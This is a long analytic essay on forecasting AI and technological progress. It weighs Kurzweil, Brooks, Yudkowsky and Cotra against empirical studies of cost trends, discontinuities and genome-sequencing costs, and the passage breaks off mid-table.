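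AI has already progressed further than Brooks seemed to expect. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Nine years later, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI had doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies. Either other isolated breakthroughs followed quickly, or deep learning itself produced much more than a single jump in progress.

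Brooks has since focused less on whether the current methods work and more on when they will stop producing advances. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) compares them to steam power. Mines began using steam engines at scale in 1712 to pump out water, and a much more efficient design made the engines useful for general work 57 years later. Steamships could carry a profitable cargo across an ocean by about 1838, and the steam turbine, which power stations still use, came in 1884. Steam stopped opening up new uses around 1900, when it lost the competition to power cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) may also stop opening up new uses, and that nobody knows when.

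Kurzweil's chain of S-curves allows for this, but he expects a replacement to emerge as the old method slows down. Brooks thinks a replacement takes decades of sustained work, so it will be ready in time only if someone started on it long before it was needed. Moravec relied on such a head start when he defended the trend in chips, saying that the solutions already existed in research laboratories. To judge whether a trend will outlast its present technology, a forecaster has to look at what solutions laboratories already have, which the past doubling period doesn't show.

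### Allen's complexity brake

Kurzweil had predicted that by 2045 the world would reach the singularity, a point at which machines surpass all human abilities and the future becomes impossible to foresee. In an earlier criticism, "The Singularity Isn't Near" (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

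Allen and Greaves did not expect that understanding to arrive on a schedule. In the extracts that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they describe science as slow laboratory work with "unpredictable flashes of insight", and write that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". They also thought that progress gets harder, because the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake.

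In Kurzweil's model, W′ = k · W, the complexity brake makes k fall as knowledge W rises. If k falls in inverse proportion to W, their product stays constant, so knowledge grows by the same amount each year and each doubling takes longer than the last.

In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes Allen and Greaves, who expect the brake to be severe in brain science because evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain individually, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. Kling thought the same problem affected cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a new theory sometimes makes a field simpler, as Newton's did. An example in Brooks's 2017 essay favours Allen and Greaves. Biologists had known the complete wiring of a tiny worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the worm from the bottom up was still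 less than half finished.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main answer was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression, so the brain must be built largely from repeated patterns rather than a separate design for every circuit. He also compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of individual inventions and technology as a whole.

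The argument from the genome limits how much there is to discover, but not how long discovery takes, since a short program can be very hard to find. The comparison of technology to a gas holds only if no single invention matters much, which Allen and Greaves disputed. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules and no single one matters.

The critics also didn't support their own position with measurements. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they considered three routes to the software and thought all would take too long: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts objects that a slow field with far to go may still reach its goal by a given year, and that only comparable measures of speed and distance could show whether it will.

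Deep learning succeeded with images a year after this exchange. Engineers built those systems from scratch, without a full theory of the brain or Kurzweil's detailed scans. Allen and Greaves had said that science produces sudden, unexpected breakthroughs like this one. But it counts against their conclusion that AI was a very long way off, because the brain's complexity slows engineers much less when they aren't trying to understand the brain.

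### Yudkowsky and the sudden leap

Yudkowsky also distrusts smooth curves, but his reason is that AI could become very powerful with little warning. In a debate with Hanson in 2008, he argued that a few deep insights account for most of what makes a mind intelligent. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. If a modest change in design had such a large effect, one missing idea might turn a mediocre AI into an extraordinary one. An AI that could improve its own design might then go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours.

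Hanson's reply to this argument is that most progress comes from many small improvements. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could appear late and all at once. AI developers, he says, look for useful abilities from the start, and they would notice and sell a weak version long before the strong one existed.

Yudkowsky (2021) later criticized forecasts that use comparisons with the brain to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents his argument as conversations with imaginary versions of the forecasters, beginning with a Moravec of 1988 who projects "strong AI" for about 2010. His central objection is that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the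 other needs. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive in the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts.

Computation is a better measure than watts, since it is closer to what a brain does with its energy. But the stronger part of the objection is that the computation an AI needs depends on how much its designers know. Each good idea lowers the amount of computation that hardware must reach, and nobody can know in advance by how much. The forecasters' own estimates of that amount had also changed greatly. Yudkowsky points out that Cotra's proposal would require about ten trillion times the computation of the single brain on which earlier estimates had relied, a difference of 43 doublings.

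Yudkowsky thinks some things about AI are predictable. Human brains prove that the problem has a solution, so he considers it a good bet that researchers will eventually find one. But he thinks forecasters almost never get the timing of a new development right until it is two years away, and often not even then. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons, he writes, but they did not predict that the weapons would arrive in 1945.

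Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote her report there, defended the report. He says in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is about assumptions the report explicitly does not make, such as that transformative AI has to come from today's machine-learning methods. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that people have found in the method but still considers it useful. He argues that transformative AI would probably exist by the time developers could afford to train a model as large as a brain by brute force, and that a better idea would only bring the date forward. On this reading, the report gives a rough latest date, which is compatible with separate reasons to expect transformative AI sooner.

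Yudkowsky answers this in his dialogue. He argues that if better ideas are likely to arrive before the brute-force method becomes affordable, a forecast centred on 2050 is predictably too late, and the forecaster should move it earlier. Cotra's report did spread its probabilities widely, with 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky offered few numbers of his own, although he once accepted even odds on 2030 in a bet that was not entirely serious.

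*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by 2026 most dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It also finds that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up better than those of her critics. Yudkowsky was right that her central date was too late, but AI came closer mainly because developers scaled up existing methods, as she had assumed.

### Long waits and short ones

Brooks and Yudkowsky can agree that insights arrive irregularly and still expect very different futures. A simple model shows how. Suppose that AI lacks one major insight and that the chance of somebody finding it is the same every year. If the average wait is ten years, the probability that the insight is still missing after t years is

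P(t) = e^(−t/10)

If a missing insight is equally likely to be found in any year until it is found, and the average wait is ten years, there is a one in ten chance that researchers find it within about 13 months and a one in ten chance that it takes them more than 23 years. If five such insights are missing, and researchers can look for each only after finding the one before, the average wait for all five is 50 years, and the chance of finding them within 24 years is about one in ten.

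Now suppose that AI still needs 100 small advances, each of which takes a tenth of a year on average. The average total is again ten years, but good and bad luck largely cancel out. Four times out of five, the wait is between 8.7 and 11.3 years. Extrapolation works well in this case, which is the one Hanson describes.

Yudkowsky's fears fit the case in which one insight is missing and would bring a very large gain. Brooks's view is closer to the case in which several are missing. In 2017 he wrote that AGI research was mostly stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that had troubled the field for at least fifty years, and he suggested that humans might not be clever enough to solve them. We can't use the model to decide between the two cases, because it requires an average waiting time, which nobody can estimate reliably from a single event such as deep learning. The history of other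 technologies at least gives some idea of how common large jumps are.

Brooks also rejects the idea that a powerful AI could take the world by surprise. He argues that merely annoying machines would come first, then more intelligent and hostile ones, and only much later a malevolent superintelligence. People would gain experience with these machines and change both the machines and their surroundings. This is close to Christiano's argument for gradual change, although Brooks expects the underlying research to advance in jumps. Even an invention that appears suddenly in a laboratory can take a long time to affect everyone else.

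### From a working machine to a changed economy

A forecaster who knew exactly when a robot could first do a job still would not know when robots would do it everywhere. In 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, remarking that turning ideas into reality is hard and deploying them at scale is "even harder" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, 2026). In his August 2026 essay, he separates four processes that he thinks people confuse and gives each its own pace.

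| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, up to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks took about 60 years |
| Hype | Often very fast | AI agents went from nothing to bus advertisements in about a year |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and Microsoft adopted its descendant Linux in 2012 |
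| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Self-driving cars show how long the gaps can be. Brooks attended a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo, Google's sister company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which he considered tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. The one he had taken the night before dropped him at the wrong place, after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer service.

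The delays have practical causes. A company can copy software for almost nothing, but it has to manufacture every robot and build the supply chains to do so. Old technology also stays in use for decades. Brooks noted in 2017 that many cars then on sale would still be on the road in 2040, and that new factories were still using a type of controller introduced in 1968. One large maker of these controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

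A reader of the August essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with AI. Brooks answered that this was the usual mistake of thinking "this time is different". He dismissed the idea too quickly, because he relied on examples he chose himself rather than a count of how long technologies in general take to spread. Chatbots fit his answer poorly, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These people already owned the phones and computers they needed. Reorganising a business around AI takes longer, and the adoption times in his essay mostly concern changes of that kind.

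Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a similar distinction without sharing Brooks's doubts about the pace of research. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that no milestone AI companies could reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November he, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani published "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Slow deployment is therefore not evidence that AI itself is improving slowly.

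Narayanan says in the keynote that his view of AI as a "normal technology" holds unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. The deployment delay is also likely to be shortest for such AI. A company that builds a better AI researcher can immediately use it on its own computers, without having to persuade customers or manufacture anything except more chips. A household robot has to go through factories and supply chains and then work in other people's homes.

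## What the records of many technologies show about steady and sudden progress

The examples in this dispute, from iPods to steam engines, are weak evidence about technology in general, because anyone can pick a case of steady or sudden progress. Several groups of researchers have instead collected the records of dozens of technologies and checked how well past trends would have predicted what came next.

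### Moore's Law and Wright's Law

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data up to a past year, forecasting later costs, and comparing those forecasts with the actual costs. Fitting a curve to a whole record is much easier, because the curve can be adjusted to match years that a real forecaster could not have seen. One formula, which combined the effects of time and production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

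Two of the simplest formulas gave good forecasts. In the general form of Moore's Law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's Law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. Wright's Law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) also found the advantage of Wright's Law to be slight.

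This is odd, because the two laws disagree about what causes progress. If Wright's Law is right, a government can make solar panels cheaper by ordering more of them. If Moore's Law is right, it can only wait. Nagy and colleagues credit the explanation to an earlier researcher, Sahal, who noticed that the laws become the same thing when production grows exponentially. Let cost fall at a yearly rate r while cumulative production x grows at a yearly rate g:

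cost = B · e^(−rt)

x = A · e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting the result into the first gives

cost = B · (x/A)^(−r/g)

which is Wright's Law with an exponent of r/g. In almost every one of the 62 records, production had in fact grown roughly exponentially, and the measured exponents lay close to r/g. Production rarely shrank for long, so the data contain few cases that could show which law is the true one.

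Once production stops growing at its old rate, a forecaster needs to know whether costs fall with time, as in Moore's Law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's Law. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and these doublings have taken three years each. The cost then halves about every nine years, and both laws fit the record perfectly. If production slows so that the next doublings take six years each, Moore's Law still predicts that the cost will halve in about nine years, while Wright's Law predicts nearly nineteen.

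Nagy and colleagues' data suggest that exponential improvement is not rare, although they quote Bill Gates as saying that it is and that computing has spoiled people. Beer and gas pipelines also follow a version of Moore's Law, but much more slowly, so computing stands out only for its speed. The choice of formula matters less than the choice of technology, since forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

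### A random walk with drift

Knowing that a trend usually continues is of limited use without knowing how far it tends to stray. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out an answer by changing what they assumed about bad years. The ordinary way to fit Moore's Law is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treat every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assumed that departures last. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

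y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and the shock is random. This is a random walk with drift. After a bad year the technology resumes its usual rate of improvement but doesn't catch up on what it lost.

By 2009, when the data of Nagy and colleagues end, the cost of solar power had risen above its long-run trend. Their fitted line therefore implied a sharp drop back to the trend the next year. A random walk instead starts from the latest cost and predicts only an ordinary year's fall.

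Forecasts from a random walk go wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up, and the forecaster has estimated the drift from a limited number of past years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster has n past yearly changes to work with, the expected squared error of a forecast T years ahead is

K² · (n−1)/(n−3) · (T + T²/n)

The T in the last bracket comes from the accumulating shocks. The T²/n comes from the error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year and so grows faster. It exceeds T once the forecast covers a longer period than the record. The fraction (n−1)/(n−3) accounts for K also being an estimate, and it hardly matters when the record is long.

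Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made more than 6,000 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. This happened because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Adding a correlation parameter θ, set to 0.63, made the predicted errors match the real ones. Farmer and Lafond also looked for extreme errors, which would be common if giant leaps were common, and found little sign of more than a bell curve would produce.

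With the correlation included, and a long record, the expected squared error becomes

K²/(1+θ²) · [(1 + 2θ(n−1)/n + θ²)(T + T²/n) − 2θ]

Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The drift was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, the typical shock was 0.15, and there were 33 past yearly changes. The year 2030 is 17 years ahead, so the calculation goes as follows:

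1. The drift lowers the logarithm of the cost by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, which takes the central forecast to $0.15.
2. T + T²/n is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8, and the square bracket comes to 66.2.
3. Multiplying by 0.15² and dividing by 1 + 0.63² gives a squared error of 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03.
4. Two standard deviations either way, which should cover 95% of outcomes, multiply or divide the cost by about 7.9. The range for 2030 is therefore $0.02 to $1.18.

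The top of the range is higher than the 2013 price. Farmer and Lafond estimate about a 5% chance that the price will not fall by 2030, even though it had dropped by a factor of more than 2,000 since 1956. That is a wide range for one of the better-documented technologies in the collection. But forecasts without error bars can be worse. Farmer and Lafond note that experts on American nuclear power underestimated its cost by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

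Their estimates for other technologies can go into the same formula. The typical errors below are one standard deviation for a ten-year forecast.

| Technology | Time for cost to halve | Typical error after 10 years | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 1.2 years | factor of 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Transistors | 1.4 years | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Memory chips | 1.5 years | factor of 6.2 | 4.1 |
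| Solar modules | 6.9 years | factor of 2.1 | 7.3 |
| Milk (US) | 35 years | factor of 1.1 | 4.5 |

A ten-year forecast of transistor costs will probably be off by a factor of about three. Transistor costs fall that much in little more than two years, so the forecast is still quite good at predicting when they will reach a given level. A ten-year forecast for solar modules is closer on cost but can easily miss the date by seven years.

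When a technology's costs fall faster, they also fall less evenly. Across the 53 technologies, the typical size of a shock rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, and genome sequencing had both the fastest improvement and the largest shocks. An uneven record is therefore not a sign that a technology is improving slowly. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this link between speed and unevenness in advance. They suggest that investors may accept more risk for a higher return, or that rapid improvement may magnify fluctuations.

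These results probably make technology look more predictable than it is. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten years of unbroken data in the same unit. Farmer and Lafond drew mostly on the same database and then removed the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster does not know whether a young technology's cost will fall like that of solar power or rise like that of nuclear power.

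### Steps and waits

Researchers who study rival products have found much less regular progress. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported that technologies improve in irregular steps separated by long plateaus. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and tested it against Moore's Law.

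For each technology, the model predicts how long it will stay at its current level and how far it will then jump. Both predictions start from the technology's own history, but the model gives more weight to the histories of other technologies when this one has made only a few steps. The model can also account for circumstances such as the number of competing technologies. In the data, higher numbers of competing technologies were associated with smaller steps and longer waits.

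Sood and colleagues used 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, printers, computer memory and car batteries. For each technology, they tracked the best product on sale by a single measure, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. They hid the most recent five years, fitted the models to the rest, and compared the forecasts with the hidden data. They measured error as the average gap between the logarithms of the forecast and the real performance.

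| Forecast | Median error | Roughly equal to being wrong by |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law (exponential) | 0.45 | 57% |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 31% |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 27% |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 22% |

When the models also included the information about competitors and other circumstances, the error fell to 0.13 for Step And Wait and to 0.30 for Moore's Law. Step And Wait gave the best forecast for ten of the 25 technologies, and Moore's Law for one.

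The result is less impressive than it first appears, because assuming no change for five years worked almost as well as the basic Step And Wait model and much better than Moore's Law. Half of the technologies had an average wait of 4.5 years or more, so many of them took one step or none in a five-year test. Most of the new model's advantage must have come from expecting little change. Over 20 years, assuming no change would be a very poor way to forecast anything that improves.

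Much of the researchers' disagreement with Farmer and Lafond also comes from measuring different things. A record of the best product on sale changes only when a company launches a better one, so it always moves in steps. The average cost of a technology across an industry reflects many factories and products, so it can fall slightly every year while the best product stays the same.

How smooth a technology's progress looks over the long run depends on the size of its steps. Incandescent lamps improved by an average of about 12% at a time, with nearly 20 years between steps. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months, which would be hard to tell from a smooth curve on a chart covering several decades. Fibre-optic transmission advanced in roughly ninefold steps less than two years apart, so its progress was both extremely uneven and extremely fast.

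Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's Law does not generalise, and they are right that no single doubling period fits all technologies. According to a popular rule, the density of magnetic storage doubles every 13 months, but in their data it took 28. This is evidence against forecasting a technology with a doubling period taken from another technology or from a popular rule. It is weaker evidence against measuring a technology's own rate and extending it, as Farmer and Lafond did.

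### Looking for very large jumps

These two collections would probably miss the kind of leap that Yudkowsky expects from AI, because such leaps are rare and the records are short. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched specifically for them. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas as different as ship size, syphilis deaths and superconductors. Some of the trends go back thousands of years.

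AI Impacts measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity that had been rising by 2 a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in that time, and the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counted any discontinuity of more than ten years. It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any reasonable continuation of it.

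Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Event | What jumped | How |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | From 13 to 62.5 metres |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About five times as heavy as any before |
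| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | From over a week to hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Restored and improved the link after the first cable failed |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | From about 1 mile to 25 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times as fast as the best liner |
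| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Far beyond the earlier trend |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | From about twice that of TNT to 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | From many hours to under half an hour |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material superconducts | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

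Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, which is two doublings. The first atomic bombs added 11 more at once, and AI Impacts puts the jump at around 7,000 years of progress. Grace lists several possible reasons. The bombs used a new source of energy, a chain reaction doesn't work below a minimum mass of material, and the American government spent the equivalent of $23 billion on the project. But there may have been no similar jump in cost, since AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper.

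At the opposite extreme, chess programs improved steadily. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program's rating never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and it stands out only because the progress around it is so regular. AI Impacts also found that AlexNet, the neural network behind deep learning's success with images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. But that trend covered just two years of a single contest, so it would not show how much deep learning changed what came afterwards.

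Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes them easier to find in slow trends than in fast ones. At the earlier rate of progress in explosives, one doubling took about 500 years, so a sudden gain of 15% equalled a century of progress. For a technology that doubles every two years, a century-long jump would require 50 doublings at once, an improvement of about a million billion times. The lack of such jumps in computing therefore does not show that progress in computing is never surprising.

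The counts also depend on the curve the researchers took as normal. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if measured against the accelerating growth of the warships AI Impacts used for comparison. The ship was also a commercial failure that apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun was also extreme on one measure and poor on others. The German army accepted a small shell and poor accuracy because it wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Someone could perhaps have built such a gun much earlier, but nobody had a good enough reason to.

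Jumps were more common in product features, such as the size of ships, than in measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 trends for features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

Some jumps would have been predictable from smooth trends. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of a fast liner. Aeroplanes then got steadily faster, but they could not cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles, in 1919. The speed of Atlantic crossings then jumped, because it reflected some 16 years of gradual improvement in aeroplane speed all at once. Missiles followed the same pattern, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight can only cross an ocean if it is moving extremely fast. Grace thinks that somebody could have forecast the jump of 1957 by extending the trend in rocket speed,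 but not by extending the trend in Atlantic crossings.

A jump can also mark the start of a new rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, but rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the 1987 discovery. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a doubling period measured before a jump is a poor guide to progress afterwards, and will usually be too long.

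AI Impacts chose the 38 trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, and many came from people who answered a public appeal for examples. The shares with a jump (20 of 38) and with a robust jump of more than a century's progress (12 of 38, or 32%) are therefore rough upper limits for technology in general. They are rough because AI Impacts studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Farmer and Lafond's collection leans towards steady progress, so an average technology probably falls between the two collections.

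Most progress was fairly ordinary, even in trends that AI Impacts picked for their jumps. Robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate made up 14% of total progress on average, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

### How small advances add up

Hanson expects AI to progress steadily because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The arithmetic supports him, on two conditions.

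Suppose a technology doubles every two years on average, or five times a decade. In one version, engineers make about 500 small advances in a decade, each adding a hundredth of a doubling, or 0.7%. If the advances are independent and arrive at random, the number in a decade will vary by about 22, the square root of 500, so total progress will be 5 doublings, give or take 0.22. In 19 decades out of 20, the technology will improve between 23-fold and 44-fold, and its progress will look almost like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

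In the other version, the same progress comes from an average of two big advances per decade, each worth 2.5 doublings, or nearly sixfold. The number of advances varies by the square root of 2, or about 1.4, so total progress is 5 doublings, give or take 3.5. About one decade in seven has no progress, and about one in seven has four or more big advances, which improve the technology at least a thousandfold. The average rate is the same as in the smooth version, but a doubling period can't be used to forecast progress over ten years.

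The first condition is that large advances really are absent, because a few of them can outweigh hundreds of small ones. Suppose the long-run doubling period is two years, with half of the progress coming from 250 small advances per decade and the other half from big advances that arrive once a decade on average. The uncertainty over a decade is then about 2.5 doublings, almost all of it due to the big advances. There is also a 37% chance that no big advance arrives in the whole decade. A forecaster would then see ten years of regular growth and measure a doubling period of four years, with no sign in the data of the sixfold jump that the next big advance would bring. A smooth record shows that small advances have been arriving steadily, but it can't rule out a large one unless the record is long enough that several should have appeared in it.

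The second condition is independence. Small advances cancel out only if some go well while others go badly. When they all depend on the same budget, shortage or new instrument, they speed up and slow down together. Farmer and Lafond found this kind of dependence between neighbouring years, and it doubled their squared errors.

### The effort behind a steady curve

Steady progress can require growing effort. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that sustaining Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density every two years, now required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

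The research effort grew eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings, in a little more than 40 years. It therefore doubled about every ten years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two. The chart of transistor counts would look the same if a constant number of engineers had found each doubling as easy as the last. But at the later level of difficulty, the workforce of the early 1970s would have needed about 36 years for a single doubling.

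This bears on the argument between Kurzweil and Allen. In Kurzweil's second equation, W′ = k · N · W, k stays constant as knowledge W and spending N rise. But if N stands for researchers, k must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its original value for chips, because their growth rate stayed roughly the same while N rose 18-fold. This resembles the complexity brake that Allen and Greaves expected in brain science. But the chip industry overcame the difficulty for four decades by hiring more people, and the doubling period hardly changed.

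*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes a model in which inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, and the growing stock of ideas produces exponential improvement. The paper treats it as established that the amount of effort in a field is not important to its rate of progress. Technical features, such as how strongly a product's parts depend on one another, matter more. This need not conflict with the findings of Bloom and his co-authors, because the model compares different technologies, while they follow one technology through time. A field with more researchers may improve no faster than a field with fewer, and still slow down if its research effort stops growing.

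Wright's Law raises the same concern, because it uses cumulative production as a rough measure of effort. For most of the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, production grew exponentially throughout the record, so the steady fall in costs also depended on production continuing to grow. Based on Bloom and colleagues' figures, extending Moore's Law by another 20 years means assuming that the industry will find about four times as many researchers.

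## What the falling cost of genome sequencing shows

Genome sequencing improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection and had the largest yearly shocks. Kurzweil has used it for about two decades to argue that progress outside computing also doubles on schedule. His critics can answer that most of the fall in cost came in a single burst.

### The Human Genome Project at half-time

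The Human Genome Project was an international public effort to read the roughly 3 billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA. It began in 1990 with a 15-year schedule. According to Kurzweil (2007), biologists had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome at the start and only 1% seven and a half years later, and sceptics felt vindicated. But the amount of sequence was doubling every year. Seven more doublings would take 1% to 128%, so at that rate the project would finish within seven years. At the average pace of the first seven and a half years, the other 99% would have taken more than 740 years.

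The details of Kurzweil's story are less reliable than the arithmetic. In a version he told in 2005, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*, only 2% of the genome was complete after ten years. By then the project had a draft of about 90%. In October 1998, a few months after the project's halfway point, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, by the project's leaders (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998), put the finished share at about 6%, or 180 million bases. That left four doublings to go, whereas Kurzweil's 1% would have left nearly seven.

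His yearly doubling still fits the corrected figures fairly well. Going from one ten-thousandth of the genome to all of it takes 13.3 doublings, and the project took about 13 years. Going from 6% in October 1998 to the whole genome takes four doublings, and the sequence was finished four and a half years later. The project's planners had also underestimated their own progress. According to the US Department of Energy (DOE), which helped fund the project, they had to revise their first five-year plan in 1993 because the work was going unexpectedly well.

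But much of the growth in output came from higher spending. In 1998 the laboratories could finish 90 million bases a year at about 50 cents each, or about $45 million a year. At that capacity, the remaining 2.8 billion bases would have taken 31 years. Instead the laboratories produced the draft in the 15 months from April 1999 to June 2000, for about $300 million, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). That is roughly 2.2 billion bases a year, 24 times the 1998 capacity. Annual spending had risen about 5.3-fold, and the cost per base had fallen about 4.5-fold, to 11 cents. Higher spending therefore accounts for 2.4 of the 4.6 doublings in output.

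Even the cost per base fell partly because the product changed. In 1998, 50 cents per base paid for finished sequence, with few gaps and at most one error in 10,000 bases. The draft had more gaps and about ten times as many errors, and turning it into a finished sequence took almost three more years and another $150 million.

Better machines helped too. In 1998, Collins and colleagues listed as proven a new type of machine that sorted DNA in bundles of very thin tubes. That year the biologist Craig Venter became president of Celera, a company that set out to sequence the genome on its own. The introduction to *Biocomputation* (Brooks, Venter and Kurzweil, 2005), a public discussion among the three men, credits Celera's success to new automated machines, new algorithms and a method called whole-genome shotgun. With this method, Celera broke the entire genome into random pieces and used computers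 to fit them together, whereas the public project first mapped where each piece belonged.

The public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 in the year Celera started, and promised a draft by the end of 2001. The draft arrived 18 months before that deadline. Collins and colleagues attributed the new schedule to better technology and growing experience, and mentioned private competitors only to welcome them. Competition probably contributed, but the machines, the money and Celera all arrived within about two years, so nobody can separate their effects using the dates alone.

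Kurzweil's theory does include growing budgets, since spending is one of the terms in his equation, but this makes his forecast depend on what governments and investors decide to spend. In 1998, a forecaster who extended the yearly doubling was also assuming that somebody would pay for it.

### Three rates in one record

NHGRI has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since September 2001, and its published figures end in May 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The record divides into three parts with very different halving periods, the equivalent of doubling periods for a falling cost.

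| Period | Cost per genome | Halvings | Halving period |
|---|---|---|---|
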